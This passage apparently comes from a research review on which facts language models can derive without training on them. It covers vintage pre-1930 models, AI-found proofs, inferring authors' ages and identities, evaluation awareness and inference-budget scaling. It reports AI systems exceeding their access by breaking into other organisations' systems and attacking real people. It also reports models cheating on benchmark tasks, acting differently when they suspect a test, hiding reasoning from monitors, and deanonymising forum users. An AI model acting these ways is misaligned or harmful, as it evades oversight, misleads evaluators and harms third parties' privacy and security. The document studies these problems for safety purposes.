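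Another participant objected that stopping every suspicious chain of thought leaves only those that escape notice, whether by luck or because the model hides its reasoning in harmless-looking text. The idea's defender replied that stopping a chain of thought teaches the model nothing unless developers also use the result in training. That resolves the concern about learned concealment, but a monitor could still miss a derivation by chance.

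The argument is plausible for facts that take many steps to derive. It is weaker for a relation like the one between Camila and Wyatt, which a network might infer without writing out any steps. It hardly applies to facts a model can look up, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* needed only one abstract in their input. The argument is also still a prediction. To test it, researchers would have to remove a fact, confirm that the model no longer stores it, and count how many tokens the model needs to derive it again.

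## Experiments and results on reaching facts that were not in the training data

"Vintage" language models, which are trained only on text from before a certain date, are the nearest existing test of reconstruction because later facts are absent from the start and don't have to be removed. A model trained only on text from before 1931, for example, should have stored nothing about the Second World War or the digital computer. If it still produces a fact from after 1930, either it inferred the fact or later text got into its training data. Unlike domain-restricted models, which lack a subject, vintage models lack a period of history, and their training text includes a great deal about people.

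Telling a current model to pretend that the year is 1930 is a poor test, although it would be much cheaper. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that the model may recall what happened and present it as a prediction, and that it can't reliably identify which of its facts are too recent. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) reports that models leak fewer later facts when told to use only information from before a certain date than when told to assume that it is that date. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead rewrite known discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms. But a model that has read about a discovery may still recognise it, so a correct solution could be recall.

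### A model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford present a vintage model with 13 billion weights. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of computation.

They measured how much later events surprise talkie, using nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The surprise is

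−log₂ P(description) / length in bytes,

where P is the probability the model gives to the text and a byte is roughly one character. A 100-byte description with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ therefore has a surprise of 1 bit per byte. Surprise increased for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This suggests that talkie lacks most later history, although unfamiliar words also make a text more surprising.

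Another experiment tested whether vintage models can write programs in Python, a language that appeared about 60 years after talkie's cutoff. The models were given a few example functions and 100 attempts at each problem. They did far worse than models trained on the web, but larger vintage models did slightly better than smaller ones. The vintage models' correct programs were all either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, and it produced the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

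Levine and colleagues think this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. With 100 attempts, such a small change could also be luck. If talkie did derive the solution, the derivation was short, because the examples in the input supplied nearly all the Python it needed.

### When a leak looks like a derivation

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936 and what important laws he signed, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and three laws from his presidency. Levine and colleagues attribute the answer to imperfect filtering of the training text. Reasoning about 1930 would not produce a title such as the Agricultural Adjustment Act, although Roosevelt's name alone could pass for a good forecast. He had just won re-election as governor of New York in November 1930, and a reader of that year's newspapers might have expected him to run for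 president. The model also misdated two 1933 laws to 1935, and such mistakes can make a leaked fact look even more like a guess.

Later facts can get into old text through, for example, a 1960 preface to a 1925 book, a wrong date in a library catalogue, or footnotes that an editor added long afterwards (The Decoder, *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*). In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced two leaks in their model, TypewriterLM, to journals and other series that began before 1913 and continued after it. The catalogue gave only the first year of each series, so the date filter accepted later volumes, and the model learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

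Training a vintage model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern knowledge if a current model writes or judges the answers. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues accepted an answer only if every word in it came from an old source passage or a short list of common words such as "the".

They then tested several vintage models on 1,744 historical events. The table gives the percentage of events about which each model could add correct information beyond the question's description, whether or not it gave the right year. The last column gives each model's score on easy school science questions before conversational training.

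| Model | Weights (billions) | Cutoff | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 | 1930 | 53.3 | 0.9 | 55.8 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 | 1913 | 20.3 | 0.6 | 43.3 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 | 1900 | 13.5 | 0.2 | 36.7 |

The low figures for later events can understate leakage, because a model that recalls few earlier events would probably miss most leaked ones too. If talkie recalled leaked events as easily as earlier ones, its 0.9% would mean about 1.7% of the later events were in its training data. The real share is probably higher, since leaked facts appear in few documents and models recall rare facts less often.

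A correct answer about a future event does not by itself show that the model inferred it. The experimenter should search the training text for the fact and ask the model for arbitrary details that nobody could infer, such as the title of a law. If the model gets them right, it has probably read about the event.

### Hints about relativity

In a project called Machina Mirabilis, the independent AI researcher Michael Hla trained a model, GPT-1900, on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and Einstein's two theories of relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes the hints Hla gave it. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Another was Einstein's thought experiment about a passenger in a closed lift who can't tell whether gravity is pulling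 down or the lift is accelerating upwards.

The model occasionally came close to a correct explanation. When asked about the photoelectric effect, it suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which resembles Einstein's 1905 proposal that light carries energy in packets. But most of its attempts failed, and it usually imitated the language of old physics texts without connecting the phenomena.

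One apt phrase among many failures is weak evidence that the model derived the idea. Books from before 1900 also describe Newton's theory that light consists of particles, and the model may have reworded that. The failures are also weak evidence that the training data were insufficient, because the model did poorly on much simpler science. It scored 23.9% on the harder set of school science questions that Luo and colleagues used, about what random guessing would give. Some of those questions may assume knowledge from after 1900, but a model this weak would be unlikely to discover relativity even from sufficient data.

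### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious version of this test at a summit in New Delhi. Developers would train a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis considers this a test of artificial general intelligence.

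Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, had argued a month earlier that current language models could not make such a discovery. Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result. Induction infers a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction proposes a cause, or a new rule, to explain something surprising. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he sees two levels of abduction. Language models can choose the most likely of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease, but in his view they can't invent an explanation for which no words exist yet.

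Zahavy's case rests partly on the data available before 1915, when Newton's theory of gravity agreed with almost every measurement. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost none left to reduce, much as the video of a falling apple gives no reason to go beyond constant acceleration.

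The other part concerns where new axioms come from. Einstein arrived at the equivalence of gravity and acceleration by imagining how it would feel to fall. Zahavy argues that a model with only text lacks such experience, and he suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act. But he thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann nearly had the right equations but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption that took two years to correct. According to *LLMs can't jump*, current systems could in principle find such errors.

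Einstein had the same scarce data and succeeded, so the scarcity doesn't show that a machine would fail. Zahavy's argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that new axioms require physical experience, or a simulation of it. He supports this with one historical case and Einstein's recollections of how he thought, which is not much evidence for calling language models "structurally incapable" of the leap.

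Hassabis's test would not settle the matter either. Einstein first published the equivalence idea in 1907, so a full collection of physics up to 1911 would contain it. A model that passed might have done only the deductive part, which Zahavy already thinks is possible. With an earlier cutoff, the model would have to come up with the equivalence idea itself, unless someone supplied the idea as a hint, as Hla did with the lift.

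### Predicting orbits without finding the law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues at Harvard and MIT (2025) studied a case where the training data contain ample evidence for a law. They simulated planets moving around suns according to Newton's laws, then trained a model with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens of coordinates to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect.

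To find out whether the model had also learned the law behind the orbits, the team trained it further on examples of the force acting on each planet. Another program then searched for a formula that fitted the model's force predictions. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance makes no difference at all. When the team gave another model the true masses, velocities and positions, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

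Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a collection of separate shortcuts. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says they asked only whether models have so far made the step from prediction to understanding, not whether models can make it.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that changing the model's design greatly changed what it learned. The original model treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which positions were close together, and did so poorly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to make the model less sensitive to its own errors. It then learned to fit ellipses, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation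 of Newton's forces.

The researchers knew which law they were looking for, and the last change suits it well because under Newton's laws the next position depends only on the most recent ones. Still, this type of network can overcome the first model's failure. Both studies concern what a model learns in training. In neither could the model write out its reasoning or run programs before answering, so they provide little evidence about what it could derive at inference time.

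### Proofs that nobody had stored

In 2026, AI models proved mathematical results that could not have been in any training data because nobody had proved them before. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 8, 2026) presents a solution to a famous problem about the equations that describe how fluids move. The problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed within a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

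About 10,000 agents, copies of a model that work on a task and exchange messages, found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. They wrote roughly 130 billion tokens on this problem, half as many as talkie read in training. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

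The researchers asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it does not, so the instructions did not reveal the answer. But the researchers also guided the work. After about 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the researchers moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also passed useful ideas between groups.

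Some of the ideas came from people. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already realised that the outside force, which most experts ignored, might be used to make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had developed this approach further but not yet published their work. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see that work, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. This would be a small leak like those that affect vintage models. But by OpenAI's account, the pair had solved only the frictionless problem with an outside force, so a leak could have supplied part of the method but not the finished proof.

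Other results needed much less computation. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the tokens needed to find solutions to ten problems cost about $2,000 in total. On October 6, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI estimated that each result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro (Chen 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). The company warned that results without a computer-checked proof might contain errors.

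The October manuscripts involved much less human guidance than the Navier–Stokes proof. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) notes that the model received only one prompt for most problems. It tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. The model may be unable to solve the others, or it may only need more time.

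These results are also relevant to Zahavy's claim about new ideas. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (OpenAI, 2026). In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about the answer. Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of the orbit study, regards this as real conceptual progress. 张 reports his view that the model introduced some new, small-scale abstractions and did not rely on brute-force search, though it still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences and accepts that mathematical invention may draw on something other than physical experience.

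### Which facts about people can a model derive?

The vintage models achieved so little partly because they are small. On a test of common sense, talkie scored about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many weights. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would allow a better test but would still be far weaker than those that produced the proofs of 2026.

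The other difference is in the facts themselves, so a larger model would not remove it. A theorem that no one has proved yet is a computational absence, like the factors of 1,022,117. The agents can keep trying to prove it because Lean checks each attempt and they can discard the wrong ones. The result of the 1936 election is an informational absence, like the unseen coin tosses, for a model that has read only the newspapers of 1930. Even ten thousand agents could not work it out from those newspapers.

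Scientific laws and inventions lie between these cases. Levine and colleagues propose testing vintage models on discoveries from just after their cutoff, including Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and the patents for a helicopter and a photocopying process. Turing's results follow from his definitions, but he had to come up with the definitions first. A model could work out much of a helicopter's design from the physics of 1930, but engineers would still have to build one to find out whether it flies well.

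A few facts about humans are close to theorems. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is just over one half. A model can calculate this if it knows that a year has 365 days and that births are spread fairly evenly over it. A majority of voters may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even if each voter ranks the three consistently, and this doesn't depend on the voters being human. A domain-restricted model could derive such results from mathematics alone, but it would need evidence to know that they apply to humans.

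Facts that leave traces in technical data, such as how many fingers people have or how tall they are, are more like scientific laws. Much of psychology is probably at least as far from mathematics as these facts are. For example, a model would need observations of human choices to establish with any confidence that people tend to dislike losing a sum of money more than they enjoy gaining it.

Names, dates and individual habits are the facts most like an election result. Without evidence in its weights or inputs, a model can't work out which company trained it, what language its operators speak or which of them is easily flattered.

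The models that proved these theorems were also trained on vast amounts of human text. Their success shows how much a capable model can derive, but not that a model trained without such text would reason as well.

Some facts that are useful for deceiving people do not depend on accidents of human history. A model that had learned no psychology could work out that a reviewer with limited time can check only part of a sufficiently long design. But it would need evidence about the transit engineers to know which part they usually skip.

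## Observations of models that learn about people and themselves from inputs and tools

A system that lacks evidence about the transit engineers could get some from the text they give it or from its tools. How much it can get depends on the tool.

### What each tool adds

A scratchpad adds only computation, but this can help a model considerably when the input already determines the answer. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.4 on 200 very long puzzles about what is in front of or behind what. The model solved 64.5% of them at low reasoning effort, 85.0% at medium and 94.0% at high, and wrote about 3,600, 10,200 and 15,100 tokens on average. When the same puzzles came in a logically equivalent form, it solved only 65.0% even at high effort, although the input still determined the answer.

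Because of the data processing inequality, it also cannot go beyond what its weights and input determine. Documents from a tool can supply more. Let Y be a fact about the engineers, W the weights, X the input and D the documents. Their mutual information with Y is

I(Y; W, X, D) = I(Y; W, X) + I(Y; D | W, X).

The last term is the information about Y that the documents add to what is already in the weights and input. This term is zero for text on a scratchpad.

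Code execution lets a model calculate exactly, but calculation alone adds no new information. The product of two 50-digit numbers, for example, already follows from the numbers. However, a program can also get information from the machine it runs on. It may be able to read the clock, list files and user names, and check for a network connection. If the transit system finds a folder of the engineers' comments on earlier designs, it may learn more about the engineers than it could in a week of reasoning. The current time is also new information, because a model's weights can't contain the moment at which somebody will run it. *AgentTime* (2026) studies whether agents can estimate and control their own running time.

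Retrieval gives a model access to a fixed collection of documents. A developer can search the collection for material about people before connecting it, as developers filter training data, and can miss some of that material in the same way. One missed passage may be enough for the model to learn from, since the filtered biology models needed only one abstract to answer a question.

Web search also gives a model access to pages that the developer can't list in advance, including pages published after testing ends. These newer pages may be articles by the engineers or news about the model itself.

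The effect of a larger inference budget also depends on the toolset. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) compares agents at different reasoning-effort settings. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, agents at a higher setting reasoned for longer but took about the same number of turns. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, they also took more turns. A larger budget gives a model with only a scratchpad more computation, but a model with a search engine may use the extra turns to search and so gain information as well.

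A model may also have tools that its developers don't know about. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts from runs with internet access that the scan had missed. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

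### Inferring an author's age and other attributes

A model can learn about people from text they wrote, without using any tools. For instance, a comment about a delayed tram may reveal the writer's city, and a complaint about school exams may reveal their approximate age. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad study of whether language models can infer such attributes from text they receive at inference time. The study found that models could do so on a previously impossible scale, and that anonymising the text did not effectively prevent it.

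*SPARC* (2026), which studies the same problem in transcribed speech, describes the data behind this work. Staab and colleagues used 520 real Reddit profiles with eight attributes, and the models did not rely on having memorised the text. Because the profiles are too sensitive to publish, other researchers created SynthPAI, a public set of more than 7,800 comments that language models wrote as invented people.

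*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) uses 300 of these invented authors to test what information remains in a model's internal state after the model reads their comments. A separate program received a 0.174% sample of the numbers in that state and none of the text. Its age estimates were off by 6.56 years on average, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median age. It came within five years of the stated age for 47.7% of authors, compared with 24.0% for the median guess. It also did better than a simple guess on sex, relationship status and education.

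This suggests that a model that has only read a text holds information about the age of the text's author, whether or not anyone asks for it. But the program had learned from the stated ages of other authors, so it may have supplied part of the connection between writing and age. Christiano's adversary raises a similar difficulty, because it might already encode the fact it is supposed to extract. The invented authors' ages may also be easier to infer than real authors' ages, because a language model playing a 60-year-old probably writes more like a typical 60-year-old than most real people that age do.

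In the case study *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models misjudged an author's age when the writing style didn't fit the stereotype for that age. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, and explaining their answers did not lead them to correct the mistake. Older people often write more formally, so guessing age from style can be accurate across a large dataset and still fail for a teenager who writes formally.

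The same work cites a 2025 test by Berman and colleagues in which eleven models had to attribute quotations to people. Accuracy differed considerably by race and gender, mainly when the models had to infer the speaker from evidence rather than recall the speaker directly. Facts that a model infers about people may therefore be less reliable than those it has stored, and the errors may affect some groups more than others.

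### From attributes to a name

A model with web search can sometimes identify a person from such attributes. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The team first removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), and about 90% of the identifications it made were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

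Lermen and colleagues point out that people who openly link their accounts are easier to identify than most people who use a pseudonym, so the 67% figure probably does not apply to a typical user. The models may also have read some of these profiles in training, so part of the result may be recall. A skilled human investigator would notice the same clues, and the main change is that following them up is now inexpensive.

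In another experiment, the team replaced the open web with a fixed collection of accounts, which makes it easier to see what reasoning contributes. They tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, and the system could decline to answer if it was unsure. The table gives the percentage of people it matched correctly at three levels of accuracy.

| Method | 90% of matches correct | 98% of matches correct | 99% of matches correct |
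|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search alone | 26.3 | 16.1 | 4.4 |
| Search, then low reasoning effort | 55.0 | 44.8 | 36.0 |
| Search, then high reasoning effort | 54.2 | 50.0 | 45.1 |

The last two rows differ only in how much effort GPT-5.2 put into checking each proposed match. The extra effort made no real difference at the 90% level, but at the 99% level it increased the number of people found by a quarter, presumably because the model got better at telling matches that were certain from those that were only plausible.

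In a harder task, more effort helped at the 90% level too, but the system still missed most people. The team split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets, and the system tried to match them. With 90% of matches correct, it found 5.2% of users at low effort and 8.5% at high effort. At high effort, it found only 3.1% of users who mentioned just one film in both sets, but 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more. Thousands of people may have commented on the same popular film, and longer reasoning cannot determine which of them wrote a given comment.

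### Recognising a test

Models also draw conclusions about their own situation. The most studied example is recognising that the current task is a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results may not predict its behaviour in ordinary use. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and was far more aware of its situation than earlier models.

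The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

A model can consider this possibility without concluding that it is true. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use. Suppose tests and ordinary tasks are equally common, and the model suspects a test in 96% of tests and 90% of ordinary tasks. Its suspicion is then correct 0.96/(0.96 + 0.90), or about 52%, of the time, which is barely better than chance. If it suspects a test in only 5% of ordinary tasks, its suspicion is correct about 95% of the time.

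Anthropic published a narrower measure for the same model. It counts transcripts in which the model's internal calculations show it treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a real choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema thinks Anthropic says too little about how these choices changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

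Models can respond to clues as slight as writing style. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models passages in two styles, one typical of AI researchers and one typical of ordinary users. The researchers' style, with its technical terms and citations, made models 13 to 27 percentage points more likely to classify the exchange as a test. This happened even when the models were told in their instructions that they were in ordinary use.

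Longer reasoning may help models notice such clues. Baek and colleagues compared three models, each in a version that reasons before answering and a version that answers directly. The reasoning versions detected tests more often, by 9.3 to 30.8 percentage points. They pointed to signs such as an "unusually structured specification", which the other versions accepted as normal. But the two versions of each model were also trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. A model's detection rate can also rise because it has become more suspicious of everything.

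A better experiment would vary the length of reasoning in a single model and compare how often it suspects it is being tested, both in tests and in ordinary use. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) varies reasoning effort within the same models, in some of them from 2,480 to 16,000 tokens, but compares how often they exploit flaws in their tasks. This increased slightly with effort. The models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test, but this gives only a lower bound on how often they suspected one, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

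Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a large gap between what models represent internally and what they write. They applied a simple formula to the internal states of six openly available models with up to 49 billion weights. Given a test question and an ordinary conversation, the formula identified the test question more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of evaluation awareness. The formula may partly detect the difference in style between exam questions and casual chat, although a model could also use that difference as a clue.

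This result weakens the argument that a model that has to work out a removed fact again will show the attempt in its written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also find, in AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let monitors catch undesirable behaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

In other cases the input states the fact, so the model doesn't need to infer it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of attempts in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. Both models received the same information, so the difference must come from how they used it. The result is tentative and concerns a single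 task.

### Clues from files and surroundings

A model that can run code may also find facts about itself on the machine that runs the code. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* imagines a system that reads about the supercomputer in Mexico. If that system could run a command that returns the computer's name, it would have a strong clue about where it runs. But it would have to assume that the same computer runs both the model and its commands, which is often false because developers commonly run a model's commands on a separate machine.

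Models can misjudge whether the people they encounter are real. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and it gave invalid reasons for this. They found similar results in models from other companies.

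The model correctly recognized that it was in a test but wrongly concluded from this that nobody real could be affected. A developer who keeps self-knowledge out of a model to make it safer would therefore also have to consider what the model may wrongly infer about itself. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so a lack of knowledge does not explain those attacks.

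### What the models already knew

All the models in these studies had learned a great deal about people and AI from their training data before testing. A model can guess an author's age from a few comments because that data includes text by and about people of all ages. It can treat citations and technical terms as signs of a test because the data also includes text about AI researchers and the tests they run.

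Some apparent inferences may be recall. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) sorts the reasons small models give for classifying a prompt as a test into categories that include task format, memorised material and reasoning about the situation. A model that recognises a question from a published benchmark has not worked out anything about its surroundings.

Heidari and colleagues traced how two Olmo models came to distinguish internally between tests and conversations during training. The distinction was already present after the first stage, in which a model only learns to predict text, and became clearer when the developers trained the models on example answers. The models had apparently learned much of what they needed to make the distinction from general text, before any training as assistants.

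The studies therefore show that a model with this background can infer particular facts about an author or about its own situation, sometimes from very little information, but not that a domain-restricted model could do so without the background. Such a model might notice that some prompts contain more citations than others without knowing what citations are for or that anyone tests AI systems.

Web search could supply the missing background, but only to a model that can read the results and has some reason to search. A model trained on engineering reports in English could read an article about the transit engineers, but one trained only on tables of numbers would first have to learn English from the pages it retrieved.

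## Measurements of performance at different inference budgets

Researchers have measured the effect of larger inference budgets mostly on tasks such as breaking into a practice computer network or repairing a program. These tests show how much a result can depend on when the evaluator stops the model, but they don't measure what a model knows about people.

### Capability curves

Most tests give a model one fixed budget and report one score. A capability curve shows the score at every budget up to some limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) plots these curves for private cybersecurity tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. For about 8% of the tasks, no model succeeded until the budget passed 10 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have made those tasks appear beyond the models' ability.

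Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion tokens. An attempt with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so an attempt with 1.25 billion would cost about $250.

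If a curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but a cap on the number of turns or poor management of the context window can also flatten a curve.

METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, points out that results may depend on whether an evaluator measures performance at every budget from one long attempt or starts a new attempt for each budget. People plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, and models may too. A model that expects 50 million tokens may use the first million less efficiently than one that expects only a million.

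### Long attempts and repeated attempts

An evaluator can spend a budget serially, on one long attempt in which the model can correct its mistakes, or in parallel, on several shorter attempts that start afresh. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the two. They tested three Anthropic and three OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks:

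- FrontierMath, which contains very hard mathematics problems.
- Humanity's Last Exam, which asks expert questions from many fields.
- TerminalBench, in which a model works through a computer's command line.
- SWE-Bench Pro, in which it repairs real software.
- HealthBench, in which it answers medical queries and receives partial credit according to criteria that doctors wrote.

When the context window filled up, the model replaced earlier text with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts it learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it learned only that the software had saved the answer.

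On all the benchmarks except HealthBench, an attempt scores 0 until the model first submits a correct answer and 1 from then on, even if the model later changes its answer. The curve averages these scores over all attempts, so it never falls. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores were lower on most benchmarks. The curve therefore measures whether the model has submitted a correct answer at any point, which is less than most people mean by knowing the answer.

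The table gives the average gains in percentage points. The last column compares ten short attempts with one long attempt on the same total budget, and the ten count as a success if any of them succeeds. In the last two columns, a HealthBench answer counts as correct if it scores above 0.38, the median.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting | Gain from ten short attempts |
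|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

The two largest gains in the fourth column varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The software gains are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that performance on software tasks improves by about 25% when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

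Short attempts help only if each one is long enough to finish the task. On HealthBench, ten short attempts began to outperform one long attempt at a total of about 23,000 tokens. On the mathematics and software benchmarks, they did so only near the largest budget. Newer models benefited less from starting again, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

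### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR uses a probability of 50%, and AISI often uses 80%. Evaluators estimate the time horizon by testing the model on tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve to its success rates.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's test suite. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in the suite and used experts' estimates for the rest.

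In AISI's July results, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated time horizon of the best current models from roughly 2 hours to 14. One recent model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. In May the longest task in the suite took an estimated 12 hours, so unless AISI has added longer ones, 14 hours is an extrapolation. AISI also wrote in May that without the 2.5-million-token limit, models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks with the limit, and all six without it.

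A separate study by the firm Lyptus Research found a similar result. It put the 50% horizon of two leading models at about three hours with 2 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Rerunning one model's failures with 10 million tokens raised its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study. Some of that increase may come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens.

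### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also compared the time a person needs for a task with the smallest number of tokens any tested model used to solve it. The comparison covers 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The relationship is a power law,

tokens ∝ (human time)^a,

with a between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. If a is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. If a is 0.7, it needs about five times as many.

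AISI illustrates this with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Taken literally, these figures rise too fast for the law, because going from one thousand tokens to one million while the time increases 60-fold would require an exponent of about 1.7. They fit only if "thousands" means several hundred thousand, so they are a poor basis for choosing a budget.

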